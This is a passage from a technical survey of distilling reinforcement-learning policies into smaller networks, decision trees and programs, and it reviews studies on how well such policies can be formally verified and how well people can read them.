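At the smaller limit, the share of images with a proof rose from 1.2% to 64.4%, although the network's size did not change. The teacher withstood attacks on 73% of the images, but the verifier could prove almost none of this robustness. Distillation contributed little to the gain, since students trained with the same bounds but no teacher reached 63.5%, against an average of 64.4% with one. The teacher mainly improved accuracy, by nearly two points.

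Accuracy fell by 7 points with the smaller limit and 23 with the larger, a much greater loss than in the control tasks. A controller for a pendulum or a cart can often be smooth and still work, while an image classifier may need to react sharply to small details. A policy that steers from camera images might have the same problem, though De Palma's experiments don't include one.

### Training a policy that is easy to verify

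An engineer can also skip the large teacher and train a policy whose form suits the verifier from the start. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), cut the state space into boxes and give each box its own linear rule. During training, a neural network receives only the edges of the box that contains the current state, and outputs the coefficients of that box's rule:

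a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

The network receives the same input everywhere in a box, so it outputs the same coefficients throughout that box. After training, the engineer runs the network once per box, writes down the coefficients and discards the network. In one example with four boxes, the rule for the box where both variables lie between −2 and 0 is a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂. The rules reproduce the trained policy exactly, whereas a distilled student only approximates its teacher.

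Tian and colleagues compared these policies with ordinary ones in closed-loop verification. They used two sizes of network for each task, so their experiment is one of the few that show how a policy's size affects closed-loop proofs. The table gives times for the ReLU policies. Polar is a verifier for ordinary networks, and LinCon is the tool they built for their own networks. B1 to B5 are standard test systems with two or three variables, and Tora has four.

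| Task | Hidden layers, small and large | Ordinary policy: small, large | Policy made of linear rules: small, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 × 20, 3 × 100 | 3 s, did not finish | 2.1 s, 2.6 s |
| B2 | 2 × 20, 3 × 100 | 3 s, did not finish | 0.6 s, 0.6 s |
| B3 | 2 × 20, 3 × 100 | 8 s, 14 s | 3.1 s, 2.9 s |
| B4 | 2 × 20, 3 × 100 | 2 s, 5 s | 1.4 s, 1.4 s |
| B5 | 3 × 100, 4 × 200 | 7 s, 49 s | 3.3 s, 3.3 s |
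| Tora | 3 × 20, 4 × 100 | 30 s, 53 s | 1.6 s, 1.6 s |

Polar took longer to verify the larger ordinary policy every time, and twice it did not finish. With tanh neurons, which follow a smooth curve, Polar took four to seven times as long on the larger policy for four tasks and failed on the other two. Factors other than size also mattered, since Polar finished B5 with 800 neurons but failed on B2 with 300. Each policy also came from its own training run, and Tian and colleagues found that results can differ greatly between two networks of the same size with different weights.

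The linear rules took about the same time to verify regardless of the size of the network that produced them. They earned returns similar to those of ordinary policies but took somewhat longer to train. LinCon verified a cart-and-pole policy in 151 seconds and a quadrotor policy over 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. Polar finished neither task on ordinary policies with three layers of 64 neurons, and completed only two steps of the quadrotor task in two hours.

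These tasks favor the method because they needed few boxes. B1 and the quadrotor needed one each, so a single linear rule for each control output was enough, and the cart and pole needed 16. A task with 12 variables would need 4,096 boxes if each variable had to be split in two. The policy's output can also jump when the state crosses from one box to the next, although the policy handled sensor noise about as well as an ordinary one did.

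### What verifiers can handle now

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on more than the number of neurons. In 2019 Neurify proved properties of DAVE-2, a driving network with 81,405 neurons, while a year later Guidotti and colleagues found that three other tools could hardly verify a classifier with 112. The size of the input region probably explains much of the difference, because fewer ReLUs are unstable in a smaller region. DAVE-2's pixels could change by 2, under 1% of the usual range of 0 to 255, and the classifier's pixels by 0.1, which is normally a tenth of the range.

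Verifiers have also improved since then. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that CROWN won the international verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare competition tools on fully connected ReLU policies for aircraft collision avoidance, formation flying, CartPole and Lunar Lander, checking whether sensor noise can change the action. Tools that propagate bounds and split only where necessary, including a version of CROWN called α,β-CROWN, scaled much better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. These tools work directly on the trained policy, so there is less reason than in 2019 to compress a modest control policy before verifying a step-wise property.

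Mapping every unsafe input takes longer. PREMAP, a sound method, took 85 seconds to cover 75% of the unsafe region on Lunar Lander and 656 seconds to cover 79% on the formation-flying task.

Faster tools have not removed the other obstacles. A modern verifier failed on De Palma's teacher network because of how that network was trained, and faster search has so far not compensated for loose bounds. Closed-loop verification has improved less. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for it and name scalability as the main bottleneck. Shrinking the policy or making it smoother can still determine whether a closed-loop proof finishes, as the times for Polar and the invariant set for the oscillator show.

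Verifiers also handle some types of policy badly at any size, so changing the type of network is a separate reason to distil. Marzari and colleagues list transformers and policies with memory as open problems. The version of ERAN that Shriver and colleagues used did not support the shortcut connections in DroNet. After Shriver and colleagues removed those connections and most of the layers, ERAN settled all 20 properties in about ten minutes each, proving eight and refuting twelve. Replacing a policy that has memory would be harder, because a student that receives only the current observation can't reproduce decisions that depend on earlier ones.

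## Distilling into decision trees and programs instead of networks

If the policy doesn't have to remain a network, an engineer can distil it into a decision tree or a short program. Each split in an ordinary decision tree tests one input, so each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states with a single action. To analyse a single decision, a verifier has 16 cases to check for a tree with 16 leaves, but may have to check 65,536 for a network with 16 unstable ReLUs.

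### How VIPER builds a tree

The best-known method comes from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the same loop as DAgger but concentrates on the states where a wrong action would be costly. In each round, it trains the new student in two steps:

1. Give each recorded state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), the teacher's expected return from that state minus the value of the worst available action.
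2. Draw a training set from the records, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fit a tree to it. The fitting algorithm, CART, adds one split at a time and picks the threshold that best separates the actions.

Suppose that in CartPole the two actions are worth 100 and 99 when the pole is upright, and 100 and 20 when it is about to tip. The weights are the differences, 1 and 80, so VIPER samples the second state 80 times as often, and a small tree uses its few splits on the states where the choice of action matters most.

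Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why disagreements with the teacher should be weighted by how much reward they lose. The largest reward lies down a turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. A policy that always goes left misses the turning and earns nothing, even though it agrees with the teacher everywhere else. A policy that always goes right earns nearly the full reward but disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, so counting agreements would rank it below the first policy.

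| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The node counts include leaves, so the CartPole tree makes a single comparison. On Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. However, the Pong tree's inputs were quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, which Bastani and colleagues extracted from the screen images beforehand.

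### What they proved about the trees

For Atari Pong, "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" measured how far the inputs could move from a given state before the tree's action changed. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the point nearest to the state, and the smallest of these distances is how far the inputs can move. This took under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, applied to a network trained on the same inputs, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

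They also attempted a closed-loop proof for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions are linear within each of a finite number of regions, so Bastani and colleagues could write up to 40 steps of the game as one logical formula. They used Z3, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half of the box and fails to return there within those steps. If no such ball exists, the player never loses, however long the game lasts.

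Z3 found a counterexample, although the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case. The researchers examined the tree, found a region with a clearly bad action, and added one branching point at the top to correct it. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. A network is harder to repair this way because changing one weight can alter decisions in many unrelated states.

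The CartPole proofs are narrower. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first 10 of 200 steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole return to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite their perfect returns, so they instead distilled a classical controller, computed from the equations of motion, into a three-node tree with a linear rule at each leaf.

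The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at rest, positive elsewhere and always falling as the system moves. An optimisation program found one in 3.9 seconds, using a polynomial approximation of the physics. The proof covers all starting states in which each of the four variables is within 0.03 of zero. These states all lie in a single leaf of the tree, so the proof concerns only that leaf's linear rule.

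### Programs that imitate a network

A program can do arithmetic and use past observations, which an ordinary tree cannot. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, start from a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general form of the program and leaves its details open. For a simulated racing car, they allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, a standard type of controller that computes

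action = c₁e + c₂ × (sum of recent values of e) + c₃ × (latest change in e)

where e is the difference between a target and a sensor reading. The search had to find the conditions, sensors and coefficients:

1. Train a network to drive and record its observations and actions over a lap.
2. List short programs that fit the sketch, tune their numbers to imitate the network, and start from the program with the highest reward.
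3. Drive a lap with the current program and record what the network would have done in each situation.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and keep the one closest to the network on all the records. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising.

One resulting program controls acceleration using only 2 of the 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. Both branches use the same coefficients, so a reader can see that the two rules are nearly identical.

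| | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Reward per step, easier track | 118.4 | 115.3 |
| Reward per step, harder track | 71.2 | 54.9 |
| Unseen tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program lost 3% of the reward on the easier track and 23% on the harder one. The teacher was still useful, because a search without it found a program with a lap time of 127 seconds on the easier track and no working program on the harder one within 12 hours. On three classic control tasks, the best programs also scored lower than the networks. In CartPole, where the pass mark is 195, the program scored 183 and the network 198.

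The program drove more smoothly and generalised better than the network, perhaps because the sketch ruled out erratic steering. It finishes tracks on which the network crashes, so it is a good replacement for the network but does not explain the network's behaviour well. Verma and colleagues proved that the program's acceleration changes little when the engine speed is nearly steady, and that its outputs stay within bounds, though these were wider than the simulator's own limits. Neither property implies that the car stays on the track.

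Someone has to design the sketch, and the policy can only be a program that the sketch allows. *DiPRL* (2026) learns programs with only if-else choices, and notes that tasks requiring loops may get a readable but inferior program. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps its programs at a depth of four because deeper ones, although they perform better, are hard to understand. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model writes the program and a numerical optimiser tunes its constants, which removes the need to design a special language.

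### Why trees grow, and what they lose

Suppose a policy pushes right whenever x + v is positive. A network can compute this sum directly, but an ordinary tree compares one input at a time, so it has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. If the boundary depends on d inputs and each stair spans a tenth of an input's range, the tree needs roughly 10^(d−1) leaves, or about 10 for two inputs and 10 million for eight. A policy rarely needs such precision everywhere, but this growth shows why trees that work well on CartPole become unwieldy on robots.

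In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees scored about as well as their teachers. But even before pruning, the return fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on HalfCheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted kept 96% of its teacher's return, but it had nearly 4,900 leaves, and its teacher was less than half as good as Ringer and Tokic's.

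### Pruning a distilled tree

Ringer and Tokic then pruned their trees. Their most successful method runs the policy, counts the visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least-visited nodes. It runs the smaller tree and accepts the cut only if the return is high enough. Otherwise it halves the batch and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs. After each cut, it merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action.

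The required return depends on the original tree's return R₀ and the previous tree's return Rᵢ₋₁. For positive returns, the rule is

required return = min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − δR₀, φR₀), R₀ − δR₀)

where δ is the loss allowed per step and φ sets a floor. With R₀ = 200, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, a tree that follows one scoring 180 must score at least 170. The return can therefore drift down over many steps, but never below 160.

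In CartPole, the last cut took the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing performance. Six leaves are probably more than the task needs, because Dahlin and colleagues got a perfect score with a tree of six parameters, or three comparisons. Their episodes lasted 200 steps, though, while Ringer and Tokic's lasted 500.

The path was much less even on a version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, where the usual pass mark is 200:

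| Leaves | Return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 96 |
| 654 | 219 | 126 |
| 126 | 164 | 150 |
| 121 | 137 | 158 |
| 33 | 194 | 119 |
| 32 | 206 | 91 |
| 31 | 168 | 157 |
| 29 | 185 | 131 |

The tree with 32 leaves passed, but the trees with 31 and 33 leaves did not. With this much variation, picking the best tree from the path partly selects for luck, so an engineer should test the chosen tree again on new episodes.

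Pruning by visit counts is also a safety risk, because a branch that handles emergencies may be one of the least visited. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their check protects only those whose removal noticeably lowers the return.

### Training the tree directly

A tree that imitates a network may waste its few splits copying behaviour that earns no reward. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching for the tree with the best return. It alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current tree and using branch and bound to find a better tree for those values. It requires a finite model of the environment. *In Search of Trees* (2024) needs only a simulator, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree. The paper also notes that some tasks have no small tree that works.

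Gradient methods scale further. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained ordinary trees with PPO. Thresholds have no useful gradient, so the method uses hard decisions to choose actions and a smooth approximation to compute updates. With redundant branches removed, the trees averaged about 50 nodes. On a pendulum task, one of these trees scored −323, compared with −191 for a network and −854 for a larger tree distilled from a network.

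Reading one of these trees revealed a flaw that was not apparent from its return. The agent had to cross a grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner, and it did so reliably. But the tree contained no rule about the goal. Its rules only kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents controlled by networks. After the researchers retrained the tree with random positions, it included a rule for reaching the goal.

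Trees can be much smaller if each branching point may compare a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, which makes slanted boundaries easy. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, encode such an oblique tree as a special ReLU network and train it with ordinary gradient descent. The standard LunarLander task, with eight inputs and four actions, shows how much the type of policy matters:

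| Policy | Size | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, trained directly (Marton and colleagues) | at most 128 leaves | −57 |
| Ordinary tree, VIPER (Panda and colleagues) | at most 32 leaves | 87 |
| Distilled tree (Ringer and Tokic) | at most 1,024 leaves | 233 |
| Oblique tree, trained directly (Panda and colleagues) | 32 leaves | 253 |
| Network shrunk with PoPS (Livne and Cohen) | 66 parameters | 249 |

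Panda and colleagues report that VIPER needed over 1,300 leaves to perform comparably to their oblique tree, which has 32. But the leaf count understates that tree's size, because each of its 31 branching points has eight weights and a threshold. That makes 279 numbers in total, four times as many as in the PoPS network. For a two-legged walking robot, their tree has 128 leaves, each with a linear rule for every joint, or about 16,000 numbers in all. It scored 325, and a network with a similar number of parameters scored 315. The tree may still be easier to verify, because each leaf is a single linear case, but a person would have to interpret thousands of weights either way.

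### Trees need inputs that mean something

A rule such as "if the pole leans right, push right" is readable because the input is an angle. Dahlin and colleagues tested trees on pixel inputs, using a racing game with a 96 by 96 grey image. Ordinary trees matched the network's return at depth 16 on single tracks and depth 20 on a set of three, but soft trees could not complete the task. Each comparison in the ordinary trees tests the brightness of one pixel, from which a reader learns almost nothing about the road.

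They also tried kernel machines, which compare a new input with stored training examples and weight the most similar ones more heavily. A reader can explain a decision by pointing to the examples that influenced it. With suitable settings, kernel machines matched the network's return and agreed with it on every validation image. The most compact one for the three tracks stored 28% of its training images, roughly a thousand. At 9,216 pixels each, these images contain about 70 times as many numbers as the network has parameters.

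The perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the validation images were probably near-copies of training images. Both sets came from the same laps, and the car always started at the same point. Dahlin and colleagues did not test either kind of student on a new track.

Better inputs can make a distilled tree match its network much more closely. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distilled the policies of five cooperating drones on a grid into decision trees. Trees that used the 14 raw sensor readings agreed with the networks on 78.2% of decisions. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9%.

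Those trees had about 1,800 branching points per drone, too many to read in full, but an engineer can extract the 8 to 15 nodes relevant to a possible collision. A probabilistic model checker computed a 0.3% chance of any collision in a model built from the trees, and simulations of the original networks gave 0.2%. However, the result for the trees gives no formal guarantee about the networks, because with 2.1% disagreement per decision over 200 steps, Farooq and Iqbal's theorem gives an upper bound of 4.2 on the networks' collision probability, which is uninformative because it is above 1.

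For image inputs, someone has to supply the features or train a network to extract them. *ReShap* (2026) fits trees and linear models to features that a convolutional network extracts from the raw observation. The final rules can be short, but a reader still has to find out what each feature represents, and a proof that starts from the image also has to cover the convolutional network.

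## User studies and measurements of how readable smaller policies are

Counts of leaves and weights don't measure how much work a person has to do to follow a policy. Kohler and colleagues take two senses of simulatability from Lipton. The first is how easily a person can work out the policy's action in a single state, and the second is how easily they can read the whole policy and get an overall idea of what it does.

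A policy can do well in one sense and badly in the other. The table compares four policies from earlier experiments, assuming that the Lunar Lander network has three hidden layers of three neurons each and that the Lunar Lander tree is balanced.

| Policy | Work for one action | Size of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, DQN network | 1,344 multiplications | 1,419 parameters |
| MountainCar, tree of depth 7 | at most 7 comparisons | 330 parameters |
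| Lunar Lander, PoPS network | about 54 multiplications | 66 parameters |
| Lunar Lander, VIPER tree | about 11 comparisons | over 1,300 leaves |

In MountainCar, the tree has less to read, and a person could find a single action faster with it. In Lunar Lander, a person could still find a single action much faster with the tree, but the network has far less to read.

### Running time and program size instead of people

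Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that a computer could make. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 policies for common reinforcement-learning tasks, using linear rules, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. They rewrote each policy as plain Python, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and how large it was. Running time was a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and program size for the effort of reading the whole policy.

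The rewriting makes the comparison fairer. Numerical libraries perform a whole matrix multiplication in one optimised step, so a network with 16 neurons per layer may run almost as fast as one with four, although a person would have much more arithmetic to do. In plain Python, each neuron becomes a line such as

h1 = max(0, 0.4*x - 1.2*v + 0.3)

and every extra multiplication adds to the running time.

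No type of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. Trees ran faster than networks, which is consistent with the classifier studies that Kohler and colleagues cite as evidence that trees are easier to understand than models built from equations. Trees were not always smaller programs, since they can need many branches.

Neither measurement accounts for what the inputs mean. The racing-game tree that Dahlin and colleagues distilled would run quickly, but a reader can learn almost nothing from its pixel comparisons. A computer also takes about as long to multiply 0.37 by −1.82 as to check whether a number is below 0.5, but most people find the check far easier.

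Kohler and colleagues also timed a verifier on their distilled networks, and the time rose steeply with network size. This supports the case for small networks, but only over a narrow range of sizes. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, about a tenth as many neurons as the aircraft networks Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. The queries paired randomly chosen regions of states with randomly chosen actions, so they may not resemble the safety properties an engineer would check. The reported times also cover only properties that held, so they don't show how long a verifier takes to find a counterexample.

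### How much arithmetic people can follow

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested a similar proxy for readability on people. They counted the operations a plain Python version of a model performs on a given input, and asked 1,000 participants to do the same calculation by hand.

Each participant received three classifiers: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden neurons. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. The classifiers were trained on made-up data with two to five inputs, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants followed a worksheet through each multiplication and addition. After working out a yes-or-no answer, they had to say what the answer would be if one input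 changed slightly. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. On the network, participants' answers after the change were not significantly more accurate than guessing, even though they could see their earlier working.

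Participants took longer when a calculation required more operations. The count depends on the input as well as the model. One tree needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another that followed a longer path. For trees, accuracy also fell as the count rose, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend within the other two model types. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations. No other model they saw required that many, so either the length of the calculation or the type of model could explain the failures.

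If the limit is near 100 operations, people can simulate very few compressed policies by hand. Even the 66-parameter Lunar Lander network needs about 54 multiplications and nearly as many additions per action. The compressed radio policy of Khosravi and colleagues has about 3,500 parameters, far too many for a person to work through.

### Studies with reinforcement-learning policies

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants CartPole policies in the form of a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a network. Participants predicted each policy's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The paper reports ratings and times, but not how many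 predictions were right.

Silva and colleagues had already simplified the network in this study, removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to two values to spare participants the arithmetic. When shown the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. This suggests that simplifying a network can make the task bearable, but the researchers did not time anyone on the full network or show that the simplified one behaved the same way.

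Silva and colleagues trained soft trees and then converted them into ordinary ones for people to read. The converted tree scored 499.5 out of 500 on CartPole, but on Lunar Lander the conversion cut the return from 97.9 to −88, compared with 87.7 for the network.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a study of driving policies with 34 participants. The trees in this study have a small linear rule at each leaf. One path in a Lunar Lander tree of the same kind works like this: if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, then

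main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2, side engine = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

At an angle of 0.1, the main engine gets 0.41 and the side engine gets 0.48. A reader needs three comparisons, two multiplications and two additions to work out these values.

Each participant saw a driving policy drawn as a tree, the same kind of policy written as a paragraph of text, and a neural network. Participants calculated the acceleration and lane change for three inputs per policy. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the text did not differ significantly. Accuracy did not improve with practice, and a picture of the traffic did not help significantly.

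Simplifying the leaves can reduce performance. On Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as success, trees scored 301 when their leaf rules used all the inputs, 258 when each rule used two, and 190 when each used one.

Participants may also answer correctly because they understand the task rather than the policy. In CartPole, for example, a sensible guess is to push the cart towards the side the pole leans to. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a scoring method that can adjust for what people already know. Participants predict actions in two phases and rate their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer adds the confidence rating and a wrong one subtracts it, and the final score is the second phase's total minus the first's. Someone who is wrong with confidence 0.6 and later right with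 confidence 0.8 gains 1.4 points.

Opinion surveys provide weaker evidence. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four types of policy they found most interpretable, and told them they didn't need to read the policies carefully. The answers therefore measure how readable a policy looks, which may differ from how well people can predict what it does.

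None of these studies compares a large policy network with its compressed copy. They compare networks with trees, rules or text, so they support changing the form of a policy more than making a network smaller. The driving researchers could have compared network sizes, because they had trained networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters on one simulated highway, and all three earned nearly the same return, between 897 and 907. But their user study had only one network condition, so it can't show whether people would have understood the 46-parameter network better than the largest one.

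### Whether simpler models help people catch errors

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when the output is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) examined this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model.

The model used either two features of the apartment or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them. Differences in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from the quality of its predictions. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then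 estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worse than those who saw no coefficients. This is direct evidence that a smaller model can be easier to simulate, though both models were far simpler than most policy networks.

Understanding the model better did not improve people's decisions. On typical apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down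 to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the coefficients then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients.

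This suggests that supervising a policy's decisions as they happen differs from inspecting its rules in advance. A supervisor who follows a robot's rule step by step may agree that the rule outputs "forward" and overlook the strange sensor reading that makes moving forward unsafe. Bastani and colleagues and Marton and colleagues inspected rules in advance and found faults by reading their trees. The apartment experiments did not test inspection in advance, and their participants were members of the public rather than engineers.

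### Whether pruning makes neurons clearer

A reader can learn something from a network without calculating its output by hand. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as an obstacle on the left, the reader could understand the network part by part. Pruning might help by removing irrelevant connections, or it might make the remaining neurons each respond to several things.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, a large image classifier. They pruned it with the procedure used to find lottery tickets, removing 20% of the weights in each round, then looked for units whose activity matched a labelled concept, such as a colour, texture or object. They scored each match by dividing the number of pixels in both the unit's active area and the labelled area by the number in either. They counted a unit as interpretable if this ratio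 exceeded 0.05.

Pruning did not change accuracy or the number of interpretable units until the network had lost 83% of its weights, after which both declined together. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable at the start remained so, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. The extra weights had apparently not made the network harder to interpret.

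The threshold is lenient. If a unit highlights 100 pixels and a dog covers 100, an overlap of 10 pixels gives 10/190, or 0.053, which is enough to count the unit as a dog detector. Frankle and Bau also removed only individual weights, so the number of units stayed the same. They note that removing whole units could reduce interpretability by leaving the network less room for separate concepts, or could raise the share of interpretable units if the removed units were useless.

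von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, did remove whole channels as well as single weights, from an image classifier called GoogLeNet. Their score measures how similar the images that strongly activate a unit are to one another, and so how well an observer could predict what else would activate it. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which was not significant.

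The score itself may be part of the reason. Some pruned networks scored highly without retraining, even though they classified only 0.1% of images correctly, which is no better than chance. A unit that responds only to red is easy to predict even in a useless network. Von Rad and Seuffert conclude that the score may not reflect whether people can understand how a network reaches correct decisions.

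Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured explanations of single decisions rather than of neurons. The explanations were heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. One of their scores is the share of the total contribution that falls on the object. If the object is a fish and 60% of the contribution falls on it, the score is 0.6.

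Light pruning sometimes improved both the heatmaps and the accuracy. This happened at 15% sparsity for ResNet18, a small residual network, and at about 26% for ResNet50. One of the two transformers had a partial improvement at 50%, and the other had none. Cassano and colleagues found that pruning generally made explanations worse, and that the best level depended on the network's type and size. Because they tested many sparsity levels and measures, a few improvements in both heatmaps and accuracy could occur by chance.

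Their score measures how well a heatmap matches where a person would look, rather than how accurately it describes the network. If a classifier recognises fish by the water around them, an accurate heatmap highlights the water and gets a low score. The same problem would arise with a policy that reacts to a shadow instead of the obstacle casting it.

### Superposition

One possible reason that neurons are hard to read is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Consider a robot with two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, and three features to represent:

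| What the robot detects | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Low battery | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Goal in sight | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A neuron in the next layer can recover each feature by using that row's numbers as weights and applying a ReLU. The low-battery detector computes

ReLU(−0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2)

This gives about 1 when only the battery is low, and 0 when the robot detects only an obstacle or only the goal. If the battery is low and there is an obstacle, neuron 1 outputs 0.5 and neuron 2 outputs 0.87, so the battery and obstacle detectors both give about 0.5. The code therefore works best when the features rarely occur together. Someone who sees only neuron 1's output of −0.5 can't tell whether the battery is low or the goal is in sight.

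If superposition is common in policies, removing neurons could make them harder to read, because the same features would have to share fewer neurons. Removing connections could make them easier to read, since a neuron with only a few inputs can't combine many features. But Guidotti and colleagues found that removing neurons helps a verifier that splits cases more than removing connections does.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) write that compact networks are inherently easier to interpret, but that neurons with mixed roles can still make a small network hard to interpret. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's output from the robot's state, and treated each path through the tree as a separate behaviour. They then measured how closely each neuron was tied to a single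 behaviour.

In the study's simplest control tasks, one of the three measures correlated moderately (0.43 to 0.51) with how short and simple the extracted explanations were. The other two had correlations close to zero, so different definitions of a clear neuron can rank the same networks differently. The networks were all about the same size, so the experiment does not show how compression affects any of the measures.

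### Networks trained to be sparse

The image experiments pruned ordinary networks, but for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI made language models sparse during training. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models learned to continue Python code.

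To measure interpretability, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity, then counted the connections in that part. The parts found in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall accuracy.

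The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records whether it was single or double, and a later component copies this to the end of the string. Deleting these parts severely damaged performance on the task, which shows that the model depended on them.

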